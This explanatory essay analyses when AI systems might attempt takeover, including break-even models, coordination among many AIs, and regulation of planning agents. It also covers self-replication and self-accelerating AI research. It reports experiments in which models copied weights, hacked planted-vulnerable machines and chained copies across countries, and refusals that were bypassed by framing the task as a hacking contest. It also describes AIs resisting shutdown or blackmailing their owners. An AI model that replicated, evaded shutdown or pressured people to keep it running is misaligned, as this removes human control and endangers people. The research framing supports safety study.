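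An AI that cares only about the near future may gain nothing from a takeover. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that can either collect rewards until someone shuts it down or give up a one-off amount of reward to overpower people, which always works in this model. Suppose the agent earns one unit of reward a day and has a 1% chance of being shut down each day. If each day of delay reduces a reward's value to the agent by 1%, its future is worth about 50 units with the risk of shutdown and 100 without it, so it gains from any takeover that requires giving up less than about 50 units. If each day of delay instead halves a reward's value, removing the risk is worth only about 0.02 units, so almost any takeover would require giving up too much.

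Cohen has proposed using this deliberately. His design seals an AI in a room with a human user and trains it to care only about reward earned before the door opens. It would understand the outside world but have no reason to influence it. But such an AI could not deal directly with the economy, so companies might not want it.

Even an AI with long-term goals may have other motives that favour cooperation. Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check repeatedly that it has succeeded. The AI would find this plan much less appealing if the attempt carried even a 1% chance that people would destroy the paperclip. Training might also give an AI a strong aversion to lying or killing. The usual reply is that a powerful AI could find a route to takeover that technically avoids whatever it dislikes. That reply is weaker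 for an AI with only a few routes, since people may be able to give it an aversion to each one.

### Mistakes about the chance of success

The switch is sharp only if the AI knows its chance of success. An AI cannot rehearse the overthrow of humanity, and it may know little about people's secret defences. Suppose the AI in the first example still acts whenever it believes its chance is above 60%, but its estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

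| True chance of success | Danger if the AI judges exactly | Chance that it tries if it makes errors | Danger if it makes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 0% | 16% | 8% |
| 55% | 0% | 31% | 17% |
| 65% | 65% | 69% | 45% |
| 80% | 80% | 98% | 78% |

Errors in an AI's estimate of its own chances turn the jump into a steep but continuous rise. They also make early failures possible, because an overconfident AI acts too soon. If 100 AIs each had a true 40% chance of success and made independent errors, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one overestimated its chances enough to try. Its attempt would have a 60% chance of failing.

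An AI that underestimates its chances gives people less warning. It keeps cooperating past its true break-even point, so its attempt is more likely to succeed when it comes. People cannot rely on an AI being overconfident enough to warn them by trying too early. An AI that plans better may also judge its chances better, which would make the switch from cooperating to trying to overpower people more abrupt as ability grows.

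### Many AIs with different break-even points

Developers already run many AIs, and different ones may value takeover and cooperation differently. Suppose three AIs improve together and have break-even points of 30%, 60% and 90%. The first attempts a takeover when its chance of success reaches 30%, so it has a 70% chance of failing. If it fails, people would probably watch the other two more closely. A range of break-even points therefore replaces one large jump in danger with several smaller ones, and makes the first attempt more likely to fail.

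This helps much less if the AIs are copies of one model, since they probably share most of their values and would reach break-even together. Copies could still disagree if each cared only about itself, as selfish human clones would. AIs from different companies may also resemble one another because their developers use similar training methods.

One AI's attempt might also prompt others to join in for a share of the gains, or to act before people tighten security. A war or natural disaster could raise every AI's chance of success at once. In either case, many AIs with different break-even points could still act at nearly the same time.

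Having many AIs also creates ways for people to lose control without any single AI being strong enough to take over. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

- **Unilateral:** one AI could take over without help from any other.
- **Coordinated:** a group of AIs could take over by working together, and is able to do so.
- **Short-term correlated:** people would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power within a short period, even without working together.
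- **Long-term correlated:** the same would happen even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent a single AI from taking over by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But they would probably need other powerful AIs to help, for example by defending computer networks against an AI hacker, and the defence would fail if those AIs joined the hacker. Restricting how AIs communicate would make it harder for them to cooperate, but would not stop AIs that seek power separately. Separate attempts are easier to survive if they are spread over a long period, because people have time to deal with one before the next begins.

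AIs' collective power could grow gradually as companies and armies put them to work, so it may be impossible to identify the moment when a group of them could first overpower humanity. In a later essay, Carlsmith instead describes "global vulnerability", a condition in which people keep control only because they successfully restrict what AIs can do or because the AIs choose not to seek power. He thinks humanity is probably heading for this condition if AI development continues.

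### When the value of cooperation changes

The formula treats C as fixed, but an AI's prospects under cooperation can change from week to week. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay by Julian Stastny and colleagues, considers AIs that conspire against people before they are strong enough to have a good chance of taking over. Such an AI should expect its developer to replace it with a more capable model soon, so it may not get a better chance later. If news of its replacement lowered C from 60 to 20, its break-even point would fall from 60% to 20%. An AI with a 30% chance of success would then switch from cooperating to attempting a takeover, even though its ability had not changed. An AI that expected to remain in use and grow stronger would instead have a reason to wait, since its chances would improve.

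People could also raise C by paying an AI to cooperate and reveal its true goals. Stastny and colleagues think a weak AI might accept because it has few good alternatives, while an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse. According to Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, if an AI has a 50% chance of taking over and values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half of all the resources in the universe. The AI might not believe the offer, and the payment could help it seize the rest.

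People could offer less to an AI that disliked risk and still make a deal. If it valued resources in proportion to their square root, for example, it would value a 50% chance of getting everything the same as a guaranteed quarter. Its break-even point would also be higher for any given offer.

Peaceful cooperation might also become more valuable as AIs become more capable. In a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI could sell its labour and buy what it wants, without the losses and dangers of a war in which other AIs might fight against it. Suppose that as an AI's chance of success rises from 50% to 70%, the value of its best peaceful option rises from 60 to 75. With W = 100 and F = 0, it would not attempt a takeover at any point in that range.

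Barnett's argument assumes that AIs would have legal ways to earn and own things, or could at least expect to get them. It also mainly concerns violent or illegal takeovers. Another commenter replied that AIs might gain control through persuasion or lobbying, and that people could lose power without a war.

### The comparison with humans and other apes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that a small improvement in a mind could greatly increase what it can do. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, though human brains are three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently. Human ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the moon.

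Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that intelligence has a tipping point, as a nuclear chain reaction does when each neutron leads on average to one new neutron. They do not know what took humans past it. Perhaps it was language or abstract thought, or perhaps several abilities had to become good enough. They therefore cannot say how near AI is to such a point. They estimate that AI models grew about a thousandfold in size from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so a fourfold increase, like the one between chimpanzee and human brains, could come quickly.

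Those figures also give a reason for doubt. A thousandfold increase is about five fourfold increases, and none of them put one model as far ahead of all the others as humans are ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that the length of task AI can complete has risen roughly exponentially. This evidence is not decisive, because model size is a poor substitute for brain size and the change that matters may not have happened yet.

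AI Impacts has a more fundamental objection. Evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science or fly to the moon, and humans may not have been disproportionately better than earlier hominids at surviving and reproducing. AI developers do aim for abilities like science, so weaker versions of those abilities should come first, as they do with most technologies. And if extra computing power gave unusually large gains, developers would probably have bought a lot of it long before they reached human-level AI.

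AI Impacts also questions whether individual intelligence explains human success. Language let people share discoveries and build on them, so the important difference may be between human and chimpanzee societies. Carlsmith observes that no person today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. Carlsmith also expects that slightly weaker AIs would have strengthened people's defences before the first superintelligent AI appeared, and is unsure how much advantage that AI would have over large numbers of the weaker ones.

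The comparison does show that a species can end up at the mercy of a more intelligent one, which is why Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, likens building much more intelligent agents to playing with fire. But the comparison is much weaker evidence that the danger begins at a particular point. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on such a point, because they expect AIs that keep improving to surpass and kill people whether progress is fast or slow. They see the possibility of a threshold mainly as a reason to act early.

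### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a policy to address the worry about untestable AIs. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. Their central example is reinforcement learning agents trained to pursue distant goals.

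They want governments to forbid developers to build any sufficiently capable agent of this kind. Cohen accepts that some would be harmless or even magnificent, but says that nobody yet knows how to tell which. Testing an agent by giving it a real opportunity to escape would be too dangerous, and the agent might recognise a fake one. Cohen would relax the ban if scientists found a way to be confident that such agents were safe.

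The proposal depends on deciding which agents are sufficiently capable. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that regulators should first list the abilities that would let an agent escape control and take over human infrastructure, then estimate what resources and what kind of training would produce those abilities. Developers would not be allowed to train a long-term planning agent with so many resources that nobody could rule out its having those abilities.

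The amount of computing used in training is the most obvious measure. Cohen called it crude, and in the interview suggested only that the safe limit might be 10 to the power of "20 something" operations, or perhaps "30 something". He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however well they do it, because he does not expect them to pursue superhuman plans. He also expects the rules to forbid some harmless agents, since regulators cannot yet separate them accurately from dangerous ones. Regulators would choose the limit, setting it well below the level at which anyone expects a takeover to become possible.

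Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, agrees that nobody should build such agents but objects to identifying them this way. Cohen and colleagues do not specify how much computing is too much. Existing limits give little guidance because figures such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act have no firm scientific basis. Training the language model Llama 3.1 405B already took about 4 × 10^25 operations, by a standard rule of thumb.

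Osogami's main objection is that a planning agent also gains ability from the computing it uses after training, while it searches through possible plans. Regulators would struggle to limit this computing, because an agent can save its results and continue from them later, and several copies can work on one problem at once. Two agents with identical training could therefore fall on the same side of the threshold even if one planned for a minute and the other for a month.

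## The view that danger begins when an AI can support and copy itself

An AI could be far too weak to overpower humanity and still be very hard to get rid of. If it could earn money, rent computers and run more copies of itself on them, nobody could turn off all the copies at once. Researchers call this autonomous replication. It is the clearest candidate for a tipping point because a population of copies, like an epidemic, keeps growing only if each copy produces more than one new copy on average.

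To replicate, an agent built on a language model has to copy the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces, and the program that lets the model run commands and keep track of its task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) therefore defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica, including both, on other machines without human supervision.

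### A proposed threshold

In 2023, researchers who tested AI agents for dangerous abilities proposed a threshold called autonomous replication and adaptation. It concerns an agent that someone has set up in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a copy of its own weights and program, and a modest amount of money. The agent meets the threshold if it can earn more than it spends, buy more computing power with the profit, and install working copies of itself. It must also cope with ordinary changes, such as a bank tightening its checks, and have a plausible chance of surviving attempts to shut it down.

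Nobody can test all of this in a laboratory, so the proposal errs on the side of caution. For example, an agent only needs to go from one copy to a few, and the testers assume that it could then go on to many. The proposal also lists easier and harder sample tasks. Almost any self-supporting agent could do the easier ones, such as setting up an email account or fixing a small bug in its own web browser. An agent that fails them is probably well below the threshold, but one that passes may be below it too. The harder tasks include building a booking website for a client who would pay about $2,000. A developer could promise not to train any model that completed, say, half of a set of tasks about that hard, a limit deliberately set below the level at which the agent could support itself.

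In 2024, METR called a related danger "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

### The growth condition

Suppose a copy costs $500 to start and $1,000 a month to run, and earns $1,100 a month. These numbers are invented, but the running cost is realistic. Some of the models Air and colleagues tested run on a single processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $730 to $1,460 a month.

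Each copy has $100 left over every month, a fifth of the price of a new copy, so the population grows by 20% if nobody interferes. If people shut down 10% of the copies each month, the population multiplies by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. In general, if each copy earns r and costs c to run, a new copy costs s, and people shut down a fraction d each month, the monthly growth factor is

g = (1 − d) × (1 + (r − c)/s).

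The population grows if g is above 1 and shrinks if it is below.

| Monthly earnings per copy | Share shut down each month | Growth factor | What 100 copies become in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 10% | 1.08 | about 252 |
| $1,100 | 20% | 0.96 | about 61 |
| $1,050 | 10% | 0.99 | about 89 |
| $1,500 | 10% | 1.80 | about 116,000 |

The agent is the same in the first two rows. It spreads in one and dies out in the other because people there shut down copies twice as often. In the third row, the agent might work just as well as in the first, but its customers pay slightly less. The tipping point is real, but it depends on both the agent and its surroundings, so nobody could find it by testing the agent alone.

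Planning ability still matters, since a better planner would probably earn more, waste less and get caught less often. A small improvement that raised the monthly growth factor from 0.99 to 1.01 would turn a shrinking population into a growing one, though it would grow very slowly at first. Even at 1.08, 100 copies would need about ten years to become a million, compared with about 16 months at 1.80. As planning improves, the danger over any one year therefore starts to rise faster at the tipping point, but it does not jump.

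Chance also matters while there are few copies. Suppose the monthly growth factor is 1.08, people shut copies down at random, and each surviving copy has a 20% chance every month of affording a new one. A single copy then has a 44% chance of founding a population that lasts. With five separate copies, the chance that at least one does so is 95%. Shutdowns might not be random, though. Identical copies have the same weaknesses, so a method that detects one may detect most of them. If a single sweep caught 90% of the copies, the population would need about 30 months to recover.

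*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which an agent pays its running costs from its revenue and copies itself once its savings exceed a set budget. Because an agent has no legal identity, it would find it hard to use an ordinary bank and would depend on companies that accept cryptocurrency. This could raise its costs and limit the work it can get.

An AI may not need much planning ability to support itself. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that run file-distribution servers and rent new servers for their offspring. A person starts the first agent, and each later one follows economic settings inherited from its parent. The software ran on replicas of the Bitcoin payment network and a server-rental market, in preparation for a live release. A simple program might therefore pass the tipping point if it had a simple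 business and nobody tried to stop it. Better planning would help most when that business failed and the agent had to find another.

### The point of no return

Some people think that the arrival of a self-supporting AI would be a point of no return. They are mainly concerned about a model whose weights have been released or leaked. People could not delete such a model, since anyone who had downloaded it could start it again. Restarting every cloud company's machines would not remove copies on private computers, and the AI could spread again from any copy that survived. Switching off the internet would disrupt the supply of food to cities.

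The next step in the argument is natural selection. Copies that earn more and hide better leave more successors, so AIs that are good at surviving would come to make up the population, whatever their developers had intended. Suppose 1% of the copies in the first row of the table acquire a change that halves their risk of shutdown, from 10% a month to 5%. Their growth factor would rise to 1.14, and they would make up about 21% of the population after five years and 87% after ten. This would happen much sooner if the AIs copied themselves every few days.

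But selection only works if the copies differ, and computers normally copy weights exactly. To create differences, the agents would have to retrain or modify themselves, which is harder than copying. People who make this argument accept that the first self-supporting AIs might be fairly stupid and that society might manage to stop them. They are more worried about AIs that can also adapt. The point of no return would then come later than the tipping point, at a level of ability that nobody has specified.

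### Copying onto a prepared machine

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves much more thoroughly than whether they can support themselves financially. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 language models the same tools and told each to create a running copy of itself on a second machine. They supplied the login details and a machine with enough computing power, but deliberately left some software off the list of what each system needed, so that it had to work out what was missing. An attempt succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

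Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded seven times. One with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. The team mostly chose models with public weights, because a copied agent that still relied on a company's servers would stop working when the company turned them off.

Pan and colleagues report that the ability to self-copy emerged only in models that averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a broad test of language models. Ten attempts per system are too few to show that this is a real threshold. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has only about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so many systems that can occasionally copy themselves would appear unable to. Systems with greater general ability also tended to complete more of the intermediate stages, which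 suggests a more gradual improvement.

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), splits replication into separate tasks: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's computers, setting up the model elsewhere, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. Counting this way is generous, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. AISI scored each task separately, so the results do not show whether a model could do them all in sequence.

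Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared the two studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They judged the Fudan results weak evidence that AI systems could replicate, and RepliBench weak evidence that they could not. They therefore rated the overall case "speculative", and noted that neither study had shown an agent replicating for long against realistic obstacles.

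Their review covers studies they found by August 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. According to Air and colleagues, the success rate on a simplified measure of self-replication in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Breaking into other machines

An AI could also steal computing power. Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, told agents to break into a second machine, copy a language model onto it and start the model. The researchers had planted a weakness in a website on the second machine, which had none of the usual defences. Claude and GPT models copied a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights are public, because they cannot copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers.

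The table gives the results for three versions of Claude, leaving out runs in which the model refused.

| Share of runs that got this far | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained full control of the machine | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the copied model | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Got an answer from it | 6% | 16% | 81% |

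Most of the progress in copying the weights came one version before the jump in the bottom row, and Opus 4.5 failed mainly because it could not get the copied model to answer. The bottom row alone can therefore make the ability to replicate a model seem to have appeared suddenly, in three months. Three versions are too few to show the shape of a curve, but the pattern resembles that of the 100-step plan.

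OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that runs on a single processor, also succeeded in copying itself 33% of the time.

Air and colleagues then gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. They had planted a weakness in each machine, and each had the processor the model needed.

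Success was less common in repeated trials. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. A copy that succeeds 9% of the time must make at least 12 attempts before someone removes it to leave at least one successor on average. In the real world, it would also have to find 12 suitable machines. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle, since few machines on the internet have powerful enough processors, and fewer still are both reachable and badly defended.

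Cheaper devices might be enough for an AI to copy itself. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported experiments with household electronics such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

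According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The resulting population of copies might take days to double, but it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

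An AI that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it, so the condition for growth is simpler. Each copy must take over more than one new device, on average, before someone removes it. Suppose a copy takes over a new device every five days. If copies last ten days on average, each takes over two devices and the population grows. If they last four days, each takes over an average of 0.8 devices and the population dies out. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. An intruder in a smart oven might go unnoticed for as long as the oven works.

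### Whether an AI would try to replicate

These experiments mostly measure ability, because the researchers told the agents what to do. Air and colleagues write that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. But in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

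*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a similar test, in which an agent has to spread work across computers while an automatic process keeps shutting its services down. An agent might copy itself only because more copies would help it do its job, so developers could see replication in agents that had no wish to escape or interest in power.

Someone could also release a self-replicating AI on purpose. Criminals and governments already use software that spreads by itself, and safety training gives little protection when a model's weights are public, because anyone with the skill can train it away. In Air and colleagues' experiments, some Qwen models often refused to break into the machine, but describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test could get past their refusals. A low tendency to replicate is therefore weaker protection than a low tendency to seize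 power, because it fails if one person anywhere tells a capable model to spread.

### From copying to self-support

None of the agents in these experiments had to earn enough to cover its running costs or survive defenders' attempts to remove it. The growth condition depends heavily on both. An agent that can copy itself perfectly but earns $900 a month and costs $1,000 to run will still die out once it has spent its starting money.

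The missing experiments may never take place because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. The only fully realistic test of replication would be to release an agent and see whether it spreads. Researchers can instead test earning, copying and hiding separately in sealed environments, but they would then have to estimate how the results combine, and the growth factor is very sensitive to small errors. In the first row of the table, overestimating earnings by 5% would make a shrinking population appear to grow.

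### Growth without catastrophe

A population of AIs can grow without becoming a catastrophe. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, have many times spread faster than people could remove them, and civilisation has survived. An escaped AI would have to operate at the edges of society and evade the police. To remain a serious threat, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models despite having far less computing power.

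Meanwhile, companies would be running millions of AIs openly, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research, which could speed up further progress. Critics think these AIs are the greater danger because they would already be inside important institutions. They add that researchers first studied replication mainly because it was easy to measure and tended to accompany other dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have since removed or downgraded replication in the thresholds that trigger their precautions.

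One reply is that an AI could do much more than a worm. Zhou and Freeman note that it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malicious software cannot do. A population of such AIs that captured even a small share of the world's income from cybercrime or outsourced work could earn billions of dollars. It might spend the money on improving itself or on developing weapons. Even without killing anyone directly, it could make banking and other computer networks too unreliable to use.

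These replies depend on further abilities, and an AI could be skilled enough to survive but not to design a weapon. But replication removes a safeguard against other dangers. If a company discovers that a model on its own servers is planning something terrible, it can turn the model off, but it can't turn off thousands of copies running elsewhere. Self-support could therefore make a catastrophe more likely even if it were harmless on its own.

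### Competition from AI businesses

If an AI could make $100 a month in profit on its own, a company could do the same by running the same AI. The company would not have to hide, could use a bank, and could rent more computers with the profit. As more companies did this, the price of AI labour would fall and the cost of computing might rise until there was little profit left. Escaped AIs would probably go out of business first, because they would also have to pay for hiding. In the example, a fall of just over 4% in earnings would stop the population from growing.

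The escaped AIs would also compete with one another. Suppose every additional 1,000 copies cut each copy's monthly earnings by $5. If 10% of copies were also shut down each month, the population would level off at about 9,000. Something that grows exponentially at first can therefore settle at a level people can tolerate, as many diseases do.

Competition offers less protection against an AI that supports itself through crime, since lawful companies do not compete for the proceeds of fraud. Human criminals with their own AIs would compete, but police can catch people more easily than software. An AI that steals its computing power needs little or no income.

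Businesses could also let AIs copy themselves. An owner might let an AI serve customers, then let it rent more computers, start new copies and learn from experience, because each step saves work and raises profits. No step would be an obvious place to stop. The owner could still turn the copies off, but might be reluctant to close a thriving business, and a capable AI might pay, persuade or blackmail the people in charge to keep it running. This resembles the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it does not require any AI to escape.

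### How defenders could respond

Defenders can stop a population growing without finding every copy. In the first row of the table, they would only have to raise the share they shut down from 10% a month to 17%. But the population would then take a long time to disappear. If they shut down 20% a month, 100 copies would take more than nine years to dwindle to one, compared with about nine months at 50% a month.

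Very large file transfers and heavy processor use can reveal a replicating AI. Air and colleagues warn that ordinary AI businesses show the same signs, and that the copies in their experiments moved their files and set themselves up in many different ways. Each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, so people responding by hand would soon fall behind. Defenders could use AI to respond faster, and to find and fix vulnerable machines before an attacker reached them.

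Anthropic also recommends making systems harder to break into, which would reduce the number of machines a copy could reach. Large companies can do this quickly, and cloud providers can check who is renting their computers. Cheap household devices are harder to protect, because they often have poor security and their owners may never update them.

An adaptive AI would respond to all of this, so the growth factor might rise above 1, fall below it as defences improved, and rise again when the AI found a way round them. Passing the tipping point would be irreversible only if defenders could no longer push the factor back below 1, which depends as much on how many unguarded machines are connected to the internet as on how well the AI plans.

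## The view that danger begins when AI speeds up its own development

An AI that copies itself needs more computing power for every copy, but one that improves its own software could become more powerful on the computers its developer already owns. If AI systems took over the research that makes AI better, each improvement would produce better researchers, which might then find the next improvement sooner. Some people think this feedback loop has a tipping point, beyond which abilities that would otherwise take decades to develop could arrive within a few years.

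### The condition for acceleration

Software performance here means how much AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. But improvements usually get harder to find. Economists describe how much harder with r, the number of times software performance doubles each time the total amount of research doubles.

If r is 1.5, each doubling of performance takes about 1.59 times as much research as the one before. An automated workforce will also have doubled, so it needs only 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.75, each doubling takes about 2.52 times as much research, and the doubled workforce needs 1.26 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before, which is less than 1 exactly when r is greater than 1.

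The table assumes that AI does all the research, the number of computers stays fixed, and the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of software performance | Months it takes if r = 1.5 | Months it takes if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Third | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 15.1 |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 26 months in the first case and more than 17 years in the second. With r at 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 29 months. No real process can do that, so r would have to fall below 1 at some stage as the remaining improvements became harder to find.

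Passing the tipping point makes little difference at first. The first five doublings take about 28 months with r at 1.05 and about 32 months with r at 0.95. A developer could go years without being able to tell whether it had passed the tipping point.

The table also leaves out the period before AI does all the research, and that period could matter a great deal. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

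### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If research effort doubled every year and performance doubled every eight months, r would be 1.5. Forethought and the research group Epoch AI have both concluded that r could be above 1.

Neither could be sure, mainly because the data are poor. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* surveys ways to estimate r and applies them to several kinds of software, including computer chess. It notes that few fields have frequent measurements of software progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below 1. The essay adds that the measures of both research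 effort and software progress are very imperfect, and argues for experiments instead.

Even a precise estimate of the returns to research would describe past work, most of which human researchers did while their supply of computers was growing quickly. An automated workforce with a fixed supply of computers might get quite different returns.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of computing power. A company with a million automated researchers and only enough computers for a hundred experiments might not progress much faster than it does now. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the problem with an equation for the rate at which software quality, A, improves:

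dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past improvements affect the difficulty of new ones, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. The function F converts labour and computing into effective research effort. When labour can easily replace computing, r equals λ/(1 − φ) and the tipping point is still r = 1.

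The answer changes if labour is a poor substitute for computing. The table gives research effort for two versions of F in which labour and computing start out equally important and computing stays fixed.

| Research labour | Effort if labour is a moderate substitute | Effort if labour is a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | just under 2 |

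In the middle column, research effort rises with the square root of labour, an assumption economists call Cobb-Douglas. Doubling the AI workforce then multiplies effort by only about 1.4, so r would have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. In the last column, even an unlimited workforce could not quite double research effort, and the loop would fade unless past discoveries made new ones easier to find.

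The severity of the bottleneck depends partly on what the extra labour does. Additional programmers soon run out of machines to test their code on, but a researcher with better judgement can learn more from each experiment. Better software might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. So an AI that was good at choosing experiments could speed up research more than one that only wrote code quickly.

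### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

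METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fit the data about as well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speedup look larger than it was.

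METR also used non-public evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

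This was faster than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this finding without the redacted material.

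People still direct the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude made these ratings itself, so they are weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

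### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses a four-step argument to estimate that multiplier at about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. **Overall progress has doubled.** This assumes that METR's central estimate is right and that AI caused most of the change.
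2. **Software progress has sped up by 2.5 to 3 times.** A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to account for the whole acceleration. For example, if each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four means that software now contributes three. The figure would be 2.5 if software had contributed two thirds of the progress to begin with. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.
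3. **Research labour has increased by 4 to 9 times.** This assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas column above. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up.
4. **The increase must by now be about tenfold.** Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to provide more and more labour just to maintain the new pace. The assumption is that Anthropic cannot make up the difference with more staff or computers. Cotra has no exact calculation for this step and calls the result very uncertain.

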